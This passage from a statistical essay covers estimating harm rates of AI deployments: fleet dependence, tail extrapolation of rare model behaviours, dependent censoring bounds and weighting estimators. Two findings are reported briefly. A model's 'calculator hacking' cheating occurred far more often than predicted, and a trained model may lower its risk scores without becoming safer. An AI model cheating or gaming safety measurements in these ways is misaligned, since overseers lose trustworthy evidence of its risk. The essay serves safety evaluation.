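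A simple way to represent the shared part is a random factor W, with mean 1 and variance θ, that multiplies the hazard of every deployment in the fleet. Statisticians call such a factor a frailty. Once W is known, the deployments are independent and the fleet causes no harm with probability exp(−W·N·H(t)). If W has a gamma distribution, a standard choice for a positive quantity, averaging over it gives

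P(no harm in the fleet by t) = (1 + θ·N·H(t))^(−1/θ)

With θ = 1 and N = 50, this is 1/(1 + 3.02) = 0.249 at month 10, five times the figure for independent deployments. A variance of 1 means that about one system in ten has less than a tenth of the average hazard and one in twenty has more than three times the average. For a single deployment, the same formula gives 0.943, against 0.941 without the factor, so the single-deployment curve shows almost no sign of the factor.

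| Dependence between the 50 deployments | Probability of no harm by month 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.049 |
| Shared factor, variance 0.25 | 0.105 |
| Shared factor, variance 0.5 | 0.159 |
| Shared factor, variance 1 | 0.249 |
| Shared factor, variance 2 | 0.377 |
| Complete | 0.941 |

Under complete dependence all 50 deployments cause their first harm at the same moment, so the fleet's curve is the single-deployment curve again.

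Dependence between deployments makes a harm-free fleet more likely without making the system safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability to get the expected number of failures, and presents the result as an approximation for independent events. The expected number doesn't require independence, because averages add whether or not the events are related. A fleet of 50 therefore still produces about three harms on average. A shared factor concentrates those harms in fewer, worse fleets, so the chance that ten or more of the 50 deployments cause harm by month 10 rises from about 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 22. An insurer who covers the whole fleet should worry more about such a cluster of harms than about the date of the first claim.

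Dependence could also take a form other than a gamma factor, such as a single bad update that causes harm everywhere on the same day. If half of each deployment's hazard came from such common shocks, the fleet's probability of no harm by month 10 would be exp(−(0.030 + 50 × 0.030)), or 0.21. If nine-tenths did, it would be 0.70, although the curve for one deployment would be the same in both cases.

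Experiments with language models suggest that common shocks matter. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A Clayton copula, the form of dependence that a shared gamma factor produces, predicted only 2.6% when calibrated to how often pairs of models failed together. An estimate based on pairs of deployments would therefore have understated the probability of the whole fleet failing together by half.

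More data does not correct a misspecified dependence model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the coverage of a bootstrap lower bound from such a model can fall to zero as the sample grows. This happens because the interval keeps narrowing around the wrong value.

Without any assumption about dependence, the probability of no harm in the fleet lies between max(0, 1 − N·F(t)) and S(t), which in the running example is between 0 and 0.941. The lower bound is useful only when harm is very rare. To guarantee 50 deployments at least a 95% chance of no harm, whatever their dependence, F(t) must be at most 0.1%. By the zero-event bound, showing this takes about 3,000 harm-free deployments, 60 times the size of the fleet, and the calculation still assumes that those 3,000 are independent of one another.

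### How much 100 deployments are worth

Dependence also reduces what the analyst learns from deployments already under observation. Suppose that the 100 deployments fall into five groups of 20, perhaps because five resellers each configured the system in their own way. Let ρ be the correlation between the harm records of two deployments in the same group. The variance of a group's average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for m independent deployments, so n deployments carry the information of

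n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1 the denominator is 2.9, and the 100 deployments are worth about 34. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that this discount is exact for normally distributed errors with equal variances and one common correlation. Harm records are yes-or-no, so for them it is a rule for variances and only an approximation for everything else.

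A correlation of 0.1 is substantial for a rare event. If one deployment in a group has caused harm by month 10, the chance that another has done so rises from 6% to 15%. The shared factor with variance 1, which multiplied the fleet's probability of no harm by five, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 at month 10.

The discount widens the fixed-width band by a factor of about 1.7 and raises the upper limit for F(10) from 12.5% to roughly 17%. Adding deployments to existing groups helps less and less, because a group never counts for more than 1/ρ independent deployments, which is ten here. Adding a sixth reseller would help more than doubling the number of customers of the first five. An analyst can also build a bootstrap band by resampling whole groups instead of single deployments, though five groups are too few for that to work well.

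Ignoring the correlation can greatly reduce coverage. Bara gave language-model agents synthetic documents and combined their reports as if they were independent. When the number of reports on the same evidence rose from 1 to 32, coverage of the resulting intervals fell from 94% to 26%.

The right value of ρ for deployments is unknown, and laboratory figures are probably too high. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment, two instances of one model worked on the same missions, and both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Using a different model for the second instance reduced the association, but also switching vendors did not reduce it significantly further. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from one model to the same estimation question, so 30 such answers carry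 only as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

Both results come from copies that faced the same task. In the estimation study, the remaining errors of two answers were almost uncorrelated once the question was held fixed. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of the joint errors of copies in a card game to cases that were hard for all of them. Two organisations seldom give their systems the same task at the same time, so their harms should be less correlated than the errors in these studies.

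Separate deployments still receive similar tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small subset of inputs accounts for a large share of model failures. Two hospitals that use a system for discharge letters are likely to meet the same inputs that cause failures eventually, but a hospital and a games studio may not. Buying from several suppliers may not prevent shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared separately written programs in different languages and found that 81 of the 146 pairs with a measurable correlation failed on exactly the same inputs.

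Field data give a more moderate picture. Pan and colleagues checked whether monthly disengagements of driverless cars in California varied more than independent events would. The variance was close to that of independent events for Cruise and Zoox, but twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Allowing for the extra variance raised the standard error of Waymo's monthly trend from 0.011 to 0.016, so its apparent improvement of 2% a month was no longer distinguishable from no change. Changes in routes or in the mix of cars could also explain the extra variance, so it is not direct evidence of a shared flaw.

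### Data from a single model version

In the running example, all 100 organisations deploy the same system. If they all run the same model version, the shared factor W takes a single value, w, which affects every harm in the data. The Nelson–Aalen estimate then converges to w·H(t). Doubling w and halving H(t) would give the same product, so nobody can separate the two or estimate the variance θ from these data. Following 10,000 deployments instead of 100 would narrow the band around w·H(t) but would not show how w might have differed.

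This is not a problem for 50 more customers of the same version. The estimate already includes that version's w, so the figure of 0.049 applies as long as the deployments share only the version. For the next version, a new w is drawn, so the vendor needs to know θ. The probability of 0.249 assumes θ = 1.

Estimating θ requires more than a handful of versions. Even if the analyst could measure the factors of five versions without error, and the factors were normally distributed, the 95% interval for their variance would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate.

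Rates of misbehaviour can differ between versions of a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two successive OpenAI models in the study, the rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For those kinds, a confidence band based on the first model would have been a poor guide to the second, however many conversations it was based on.

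### Extrapolating from tests to much larger use

A new version has no deployment record, and its vendor can test it on far fewer queries than its users will send, so counting failures helps little. If a thousand test queries produce no harmful output, the vendor can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 harmful outputs in a million queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, argue that the tests contain more information than the count. Each query has its own probability p of producing the harmful output, and p shows how close the model came to failure even when no failure occurred. The highest values of p in the test set may therefore show how high p will go among many more queries. Their method has four steps:

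1. Estimate p for every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a third. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a p of about 0.2%, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%. Jones and colleagues use such forecasts to compute the probability of at least one harmful output among n queries, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).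 This is the fleet's failure curve with queries in place of deployments.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for another method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores.

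Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but tiny probabilities add up across a fleet. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and used the same kind of query in test and deployment. They left uncertainty estimates to later work, so an extrapolated curve of this kind has no confidence band.

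Estimating p takes many samples when harmful outputs are rare. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific sentence as a substitute for p. Angell and colleagues modify the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then reweight those outputs by how likely the original model was to write them. Their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also estimates the failure rate where failures are rare by measuring failures where they are common.

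Angell and colleagues then tested forecasts for new queries, using 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each. They estimated p for a random 30% and predicted the highest p among the other 70% with the formula 1 − P(p ≤ τ)ⁿ, which has the same form as 1 − S(t)^N. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of most requests on both sides. Rewording had a large effect on p. For one request, the most harmful of the 25 rewordings raised a model's p from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

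### The assumed tail

The main objection to these forecasts is that they describe a part of the curve nobody has observed. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that under general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three types, depending on a shape parameter ξ. The tail falls off exponentially if ξ is 0 (the Gumbel type), falls off more slowly if ξ is positive, and ends at a finite limit if ξ is negative. The straight line is correct only for ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues motivate that choice by analogy with scaling laws, the regular decline in a model's prediction error as training grows. They offer the analogy as intuition, and it does not prove that ξ is 0 for a particular model.

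Small differences in the tail's shape, ξ, greatly change extrapolations far into the tail. A score that is a thousand times rarer is higher by 6.9 units of the tail's scale if ξ is 0, by 23 if ξ is 0.3, and by 2.9 if ξ is −0.3. An estimate of ξ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish these cases.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a small sample can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change the shape parameter of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The first result had passed a goodness-of-fit test. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts.

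One of Zhou's findings supports the straight line. The very heavy tails in the raw toxicity probabilities were an artefact of their upper limit of 1. After a logit transformation, log(s/(1 − s)), the estimates of ξ for four models lay between −0.18 and 0. For two of the models the interval was entirely below zero, so a straight line would overstate the risk.

In a later test on real prompts, the method erred in the other direction, with forecasts that were too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word.

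Random variation in the top test scores usually makes the forecast of risk too high, and curvature in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of query that is missing from the test set makes the forecast too low. No choice of curve can correct for that, because the test scores come from a different population of queries than the one that causes the first harm. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test set of a million probably contains none, while ten billion queries in deployment contain about a hundred.

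Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail is close to a straight line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

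Even a representative set of queries can give the wrong rate if the test environment differs from real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with those in the successor's actual use. Across 60 comparisons, most retrospective, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted that "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared in an earlier model, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. If responses are independent, the chance of finding no calculator hacking in 10,000 of them is 84% at the predicted rate and 3% at the actual rate. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved.

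## What independent censoring demands, and what is left without it

The estimate that 5.9% of deployments cause a first harm within ten months depends heavily on independent censoring, the assumption that the 57 deployments that ended early would have faced the same later risk as those that continued. This assumption fails when operators end deployments for reasons connected with the risk.

### Three versions of the assumption

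Under random censoring, the strictest version, the first-harm time T and the time C at which observation would stop are independent:

P(T > t, C > c) = P(T > t) · P(C > c)

The Kaplan–Meier estimator needs less than this. It needs the hazard among deployments still under observation to equal the hazard among all deployments that have caused no harm:

lim (Δ → 0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) / Δ = h(t)

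Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, prove that the estimator converges to the true curve if and only if censoring is independent throughout the observed range. They also give an equivalent condition that is easier to compare with experience. In month 7, for example, the share still under observation must be the same among deployments that first cause harm that month as among all deployments that reach that month without harm.

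Censoring can be independent without being random, as when a study stops following every system on the day of the fourth harm. The stopping time depends on the harm times, so the censoring is not random. But the decision to stop uses only harms the analyst has already seen, so Aalen and colleagues count it as independent.

Independent censoring is usually defined in words as leavers and stayers having the same later risk. This is slightly stronger than the hazard condition. Overgaard and Hansen construct a case in which leavers differ from stayers, but the differences between early and late leavers cancel, so the estimated curve is still correct. The stronger condition matters for forecasts about deployments that are still under observation, for example when an insurer renews a policy at month 6.

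Conditionally independent censoring requires T and C to be independent only among deployments with the same recorded characteristics, such as sector, size and level of supervision. T and C may still be strongly related across the whole population.

### Four reasons for leaving

If a study closes on a date fixed in advance, the system's behaviour cannot affect when observation stops, so censoring is independent unless the risk depends on when a deployment started. For example, if careful organisations adopted the system first and careless ones followed, the riskier deployments would have the shortest follow-up. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, examined this problem for clinical trials and found noticeable bias only when the trend was strong and censoring was heavy.

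Censoring is probably also independent when a customer leaves for a cheaper competitor. This is uncertain because organisations with tight budgets may also have fewer staff to check the output.

An operator who withdraws the system after a near miss violates independent censoring. Suppose that the harm hazard is 0.02 a month and that half of all first harms would follow a near miss that leads the operator to switch the system off in time. The analyst observes a hazard of 0.01. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of harm within 12 months tends to 11.3%, but 21.3% of deployments would have caused harm if all had kept running. The withdrawals prevented some of these harms, so the cumulative incidence, which treats retirement as a competing event, correctly excludes the prevented ones. The problem is well known in maintenance engineering. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal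 distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, remark that an engineer whose preventive maintenance was independent of a component's lifetime would be doing the job badly.

The curve also makes deployments look too safe if careful operators stay in the study longest. Suppose half the operators are careful, with a harm hazard of 0.01 a month, and half are careless, with a hazard of 0.03. If 5% of the careful operators and 15% of the careless ones leave each month, the careless group shrinks faster and the remaining deployments look increasingly safe. With enough data, the estimated probability of harm within 12 months approaches 18.1%, while the true probability is 20.8%. This error is much smaller than the one from near misses, because leaving is only loosely related to the time of harm.

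Slud and Rubinstein give a more extreme example, with five equally large groups whose risks range from 1 to 5. When the riskiest groups left soonest and about two-thirds of all units were censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 31% at the time when true survival was 20%. It was 9% when the riskiest groups stayed longest. This second pattern could arise with AI systems if the organisations that use a system most heavily are also the least able to give it up, and the system would then look more dangerous than it is.

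### Two worlds with the same data

The analyst cannot test for this dependence because the records do not contain the necessary information. Suppose the 57 operators in the running example all left because of the price. The probability of harm by month 10 is then about 5.9%, as estimated. Now suppose instead that each had just seen a near miss and switched the system off a day before it would have caused harm. The probability of harm by month 10, if all had kept running, would be 61%. Both scenarios produce the same 100 records, and the analyst could not tell them apart even by following 100,000 deployments.

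Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that whatever the true dependence between the time to harm and the time to leaving, some model with independent times produces exactly the same data. That model generates two independent times whose hazards are the rates of harm and of leaving measured among deployments at risk. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong.

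Tsiatis's own example uses a smooth joint distribution. With time in months, it is

P(T > t, C > c) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc)

Setting c to zero gives a constant harm hazard of 0.1 a month, so 63% of deployments would cause harm within ten months. Among those still under observation, however, the hazard is 0.1 + 0.02t, because deployments that would leave late tend to cause harm early. The same data would arise if leaving were independent of harm and the risk really did rise. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of harm within ten months tends to 86% in either case, which would be correct if leaving were independent but is far too high when the true figure is 63%.

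Overgaard and Hansen conclude that any evidence for or against the independent censoring assumption has to come from outside the data. For deployments, one source could be asking customers why they left.

Dependence can also distort trends. Age-adjusted cancer mortality in the United States was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while deaths from cardiovascular disease fell sharply. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* points out that the two diseases probably share causes, so the fall in cardiovascular deaths may account for some of the cancer deaths. Similarly, if a vendor persuades nervous customers to stay, its system's estimated harm rate could rise even though the system has not changed.

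### Bounds without the assumption

Even with no assumption about why deployments leave, the probability of harm cannot take just any value. Peterson published the limits in 1976. In the notation of the records (Z, δ), where Z is the time observed and δ = 1 marks a harm,

P(Z ≤ t, δ = 1) ≤ F(t) ≤ P(Z ≤ t)

We get the lower bound by assuming that no deployment that left would have caused harm by time t, and the upper bound by assuming that every one would have caused harm immediately after leaving. In the running example, 4 deployments had caused harm by month 10 and 57 had left, so F(10) lies between 4% and 61%.

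| Month | Lower bound | Kaplan–Meier | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 7 | 3% | 3.5% | 31% |
| 10 | 4% | 5.9% | 61% |

The distance between the bounds is the share of deployments that have left without harm. At month 2 no deployments had left, so the assumption of independent censoring makes no difference. If only five deployments had left by month 10, the bounds would be 4% and 9%, a range an insurer could use.

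The bounds are also narrower for the cumulative incidence. Of the 57 endings, 38 were retirements, after which the system could cause no new harm. Only the outcomes at the 19 organisations that the analyst lost contact with are uncertain, so the cumulative incidence at month 10 lies between 4% and 23%. Tracing those 19 would settle this figure for the sample, but not the kept-running figure, because nobody can observe what a retired system would have done.

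The true curve, F, could pass through any single point between the bounds, but some curves that stay between them are impossible. Bedford and Meilijson (1997) explain in *A characterization of marginal distributions of (possibly dependent) lifetime variables* that the true curve must rise by at least as much as the observed harms. For instance, if F is 31% at month 7, the harm observed at month 10 means that F must be at least 32% by then.

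A shape assumption can narrow the range, though perhaps not in a vendor's favour. In their 1995 paper, Bedford and Meilijson consider the case where the observed rates of harm and of leaving are both constant, and the analyst assumes that the true hazard is constant too. With monthly rates of 0.02 for harm and 0.08 for leaving, the true hazard can be anything from 0.02 up to, but not including, 0.10. It cannot be lower because the true probability of harm must rise at least as fast as the observed harms, which start at 0.02 a month per deployment. It can be higher because some deployments that leave may cause harm soon afterwards, unobserved. The probability of harm within 12 months then lies between 21.3% and 69.9%, and the independence assumption gives the lowest figure.

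The same approach can show whether one forecasting model is better than another. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, bound the difference in average squared error between models that predict survival. They compare the models' errors on the same possible event times, which gives tighter bounds than bounding each model's error separately. If the upper bound on the first model's error minus the second's is negative, the first model is better, however censoring depends on event times. Their tests confirmed the ranking obtained under independent censoring in only one of three applications, mortgage prepayments, where there was little censoring.

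### Assuming a strength of dependence

Between full independence and the worst case, an analyst can assume a moderate dependence and see how much the estimate changes. Slud and Rubinstein do this with a ratio ρ, which compares the harm hazard of units that have already left with the hazard of those still under observation. At each harm time, a deployment that left earlier gets through without harm with probability

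(nⱼ − 1) / (nⱼ − 1 + ρ)

where nⱼ is the number at risk. The estimate of S(t) is the average of these probabilities over all deployments, multiplied along the harm times since each one left. Setting ρ to 1 reproduces the Kaplan–Meier estimate, while zero and infinity give Peterson's bounds.

| Hazard after leaving, relative to those who stay | Probability of harm by month 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
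| ½ | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 19.1% |
| Infinite | 61.0% |

If departing customers are at most twice as risky as those who stay, the estimate rises by less than two percentage points. That limit on their risk is plausible for customers who leave over price, but not for operators who leave after near misses, since their hazard would have been many times higher in the following days.

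A second way to vary the dependence is to use a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions of the time to harm and the time to leaving into a joint one. Analysts usually express the strength of dependence as Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 under independence. At τ = 0.5, if two deployments are chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that the one that would cause harm sooner would also leave sooner.

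Zheng and Klein showed in 1995 how to estimate the survival curve when the copula is known. For the Archimedean family of copulas, which a single function φ defines, Rivest and Wells later found an explicit formula. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give this copula-graphic estimator as

estimated S(t) = φ⁻¹( ∑ [ φ((nⱼ − dⱼ)/n) − φ(nⱼ/n) ] ), over all harm times tⱼ ≤ t

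where n is the number of deployments at the start. With φ(u) = −log u, the sum becomes a product of the fractions (nⱼ − dⱼ)/nⱼ, which is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The Clayton copula uses φ(u) = (u^(−θ) − 1)/θ, and its τ is θ/(θ + 2).

For τ = 0.5, θ is 2. The four harms in the running example add 0.010, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.162 to the sum, for a total of 0.216. The estimate of S(10) is (1 + 2 × 0.216)^(−1/2) = 0.836, so the estimated probability of harm by month 10 is 16.4%. The table compares the Clayton copula with the Frank copula, another common choice.

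| Kendall's τ | Clayton | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 22.0% |
| 0.8 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The result depends on the choice of copula as well as the strength of dependence. In this formula, the Clayton copula makes dependence stronger between late times than between early ones, so it has less effect than the Frank copula while most deployments are still running. For one customer, the difference between 16.4% and 22.0% could change the price of a policy, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two figures.

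*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) treats the copula parameter as something to vary in a sensitivity analysis. Keeping only the value that seems to perform best would be a mistake. Lillelund and colleagues use the copula-graphic estimator to score forecasting models. In their simulations, the score was usually more accurate than one that assumed independent censoring, even with the wrong copula, but its error was not always smallest at the true τ.

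For deployments, ρ is probably a better parameter to debate than Kendall's τ, which few people have an opinion about. A vendor who has spoken to departing customers may be able to say whether they were twice or ten times as risky as the others.

### Models that estimate the dependence

Some recent methods estimate the dependence from the same kind of records. They do this without contradicting Tsiatis's theorem because they restrict the possible distributions.

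Czado and Van Keilegom (2021), in *Dependent censoring based on copulas*, assume parametric forms for the time to harm, the time to leaving and the copula. They prove that the observed data then determine the strength of dependence for many common combinations, for example when both times follow log-normal or Weibull distributions and a Frank copula joins them. They acknowledge that their method gives up nonparametric curves, but consider this acceptable because analysts often have no idea how strong a dependence to assume.

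Tsiatis's two worlds produce the same data, so the extra information, and the only basis for choosing between them, comes from the assumed shape of the hazard. An analyst who assumes a constant harm hazard has to reject the world with independent leaving and a rising hazard, and will therefore conclude that leaving and harm are dependent. That conclusion is false if the hazard was actually rising.

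*Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (Zhang, Ling and Zhang, 2023) uses a neural network to learn the copula within the Archimedean family, so the user doesn't have to choose between Clayton and Frank. Neural networks can also represent the separate distributions of the event and censoring times, but the theorem behind the method requires distributions that can be identified from their behaviour near time zero, as common parametric ones can. The method also assumes that the copula is the same for every type of customer.

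Such proofs show what could be determined from unlimited data. The running example has only four harms, none before month 2, so the harm distribution near time zero is almost unknown. A dependence parameter fitted to those records would mostly reflect the assumptions about shape.

The data can still determine the harm hazard, and so the harm curve, when the times to harm and cancellation are linked only by common shocks. For example, a security breach may harm somebody and make the customer cancel on the same day. Gueye, Helali and Wade (2026) study models of this kind in *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring*. The record must count a simultaneous event as a harm, because entering the breach as a cancellation would leave the harm out of the data. Even then, the data do not determine how often shocks end deployments.

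Gueye and colleagues also test a narrower version of their model, in which the ratio between the hazards of harm and leaving stays constant over time. If it does, when observation ends is unrelated to whether it ends in harm. A clear relation between the two therefore rules this version out, but finding none does not confirm it, because other forms of dependence can produce the same pattern.

### What measured covariates can repair

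Analysts usually defend independent censoring by arguing that it holds once they account for measured characteristics, or covariates. In the example of careful and careless operators, an analyst who knows which operators are careful can estimate a separate curve for each group. The probability of harm within 12 months is 11.3% for careful operators and 30.2% for careless ones. Weighting these by each group's share at the start gives the true figure of 20.8%, instead of 18.1%.

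Slud and Rubinstein applied a regression version of this adjustment to 167 patients from a prostate cancer trial, all of whom died of cardiovascular causes. They treated death from a heart attack as the event and death from a stroke or pulmonary embolism as censoring. Adjusting for eight covariates, including age and blood pressure, changed the survival curve by at most 0.006 at the times they list. This small change does not rule out dependence through something the trial did not record. At 51 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 31%, but Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%. Assuming a ρ between ½ and 2 narrowed the range to 26–36%.

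Lillelund and colleagues give tumour grade as an example of such a hidden factor, since it can affect both relapse and dropping out. For AI deployments, an obvious candidate is the quality of supervision, which vendors seldom measure.

Near misses cause a different difficulty because they happen after the deployment starts, so no characteristic recorded on the first day can fully represent them. The analyst would have to log near misses as they occur and compare operators who withdrew after one with operators who carried on. If every operator withdraws after a near miss, no comparison is possible, and the risk after a near miss remains unknown however complete the log is.

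A small number of harms also limits the adjustment. Four harms are barely enough to estimate one curve, and splitting them between careful and careless operators could leave one group with none.

Covariates can still help when the analyst makes no assumption about censoring. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) applies Peterson's bounds to each type of unit separately and keeps only the regression coefficients that satisfy all the bounds. The bounds are narrow for groups in which few units leave observation, and through the regression model they also limit the possible values for other groups. The method gives a confidence interval for each covariate's effect at a chosen date. This interval depends on the form of the regression model, as does the older result in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*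 (1989), which gives conditions under which the non-identification theorem no longer applies once covariates are included.

### Adding sampling error to the bounds

Peterson's bounds of 4% and 61% are estimates from 100 deployments. Since the study planned to follow every deployment for at least ten months, both are ordinary proportions, and exact binomial limits apply. The lower limit for 4 in 100 is 1.1%, and the upper limit for 61 in 100 is 70.6%. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the interval from 1.1% to 70.6% contains the true F(10) with at least 95% confidence, regardless of why operators left.

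An analyst can build a simultaneous band in the same way. The record shows when observation of each deployment ended and whether it ended in harm, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies to both of Peterson's curves. With 100 deployments, the band extends 13.6 percentage points below the lower curve and above the upper one, and at month 10 it runs from 0 to about 75%. Bedford and Meilijson's 1997 paper uses a related test, which rejects a proposed curve only if every possible set of hidden harm times fits it too badly.

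Tracking 10,000 deployments with the same proportions would narrow the interval at month 10 to 3.6–62.0%. Nearly all of the remaining width comes from not knowing whether the departed deployments would have caused harm by then, and tracking more deployments of the same kind cannot reduce that uncertainty.

A standard confidence band doesn't include uncertainty about whether censoring is independent. It covers only sampling error around the curve that the Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches in large samples, which is the true curve only under independent censoring. In the near-miss example with 10,000 deployments, a pointwise 95% interval would typically run from 10.7% to 12.0%, while the true figure is 21.3%. Adding deployments would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

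An analyst willing to assume a range for ρ can compute a band for each value in the range and report the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit at each date. If the range contains the true ρ, the combined band contains the band for that value, so it has at least that band's coverage.

This matters more when there are more harms, because the sampling error is then smaller. In the running example, moving ρ from ½ to 2 changes the estimate from 5.0% to 7.7%, but the beta product interval for sampling error alone runs from 1.5% to 16.9%. With 10,000 deployments, the sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, so an analyst who reported just the standard band would leave out most of the uncertainty.

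## When the evaluator sets the stopping rule

A tester who runs the systems can guarantee independent censoring by drawing each system's observation period at random before the run begins, because such a draw cannot depend on when harm will occur. The tester also knows the probability of every possible period, which is enough to correct for the harms the tester missed. If customers instead decide when to leave, nobody can confirm from the records that censoring is independent.

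### Weighting by the chance of being seen

Suppose a tester starts 200 copies of a system in separate test environments but lacks the resources to watch them all for a year. The tester randomly assigns each copy an observation period of 4 months with probability 3/4 or 12 months with probability 1/4. The average is six months per copy, half the time needed to watch every copy for a year. Six copies cause harm in the first four months. Of the other 194, 48 stay under observation, and three of those cause their first harm between months 4 and 12.

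The tester was watching every copy in the first four months and so saw every early harm. A later harm had only a one in four chance of being seen, so each of the three stands for four:

estimated F(12) = (6 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 200 = 9.0%

Without weights, the estimate would be 9 in 200, or 4.5%. In general, if K(u) is the probability that an observation period lasts at least until u, then

estimated F(t) = (1/n) ∑ 1/K(Tᵢ), over the observed harms with Tᵢ ≤ t

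Statisticians call this inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. It is right on average because a harm in month 9 adds 4 to the sum with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The weighting also makes the estimate less stable, since one more late harm would raise it by two percentage points, compared with half a point for an early one.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate from the same records is 9.1%. It amounts to the same weighting, but with the share of copies that stayed under observation (48 of 194) in place of the known 1/4. Knowing K therefore changes the estimate very little, but it simplifies the guarantees. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) has to estimate the censoring law, so its coverage guarantee includes an error term that vanishes only if that estimate becomes accurate as the sample grows.

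The method fails if the tester stops a run early because its outputs look suspicious, which is the same problem that near misses cause. The method also gives no information about ages that no copy had a chance of reaching, such as month 13 here.

A vendor can't randomize when customers cancel, but an auditor could randomly choose how many months of each customer's logs to review. If the auditor also learns of every retirement, they can estimate the cumulative incidence of harm, but not the probability of harm if every deployment had kept running.

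### The first unsafe response to a prompt

Testers have the most control when the unit is a single prompt, since they can generate as many responses as they can pay for. Davidov and colleagues use this control to compute a lower prediction bound on the number of responses until the first unsafe one. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model to predict quantiles of the waiting time for any prompt x. The predicted quantile q(x, τ) is the number of responses by which an unsafe one should have appeared with probability τ.
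2. Take a separate set of n calibration prompts and set a limit for each, using a predicted quantile that is probably higher than the final bound will need.
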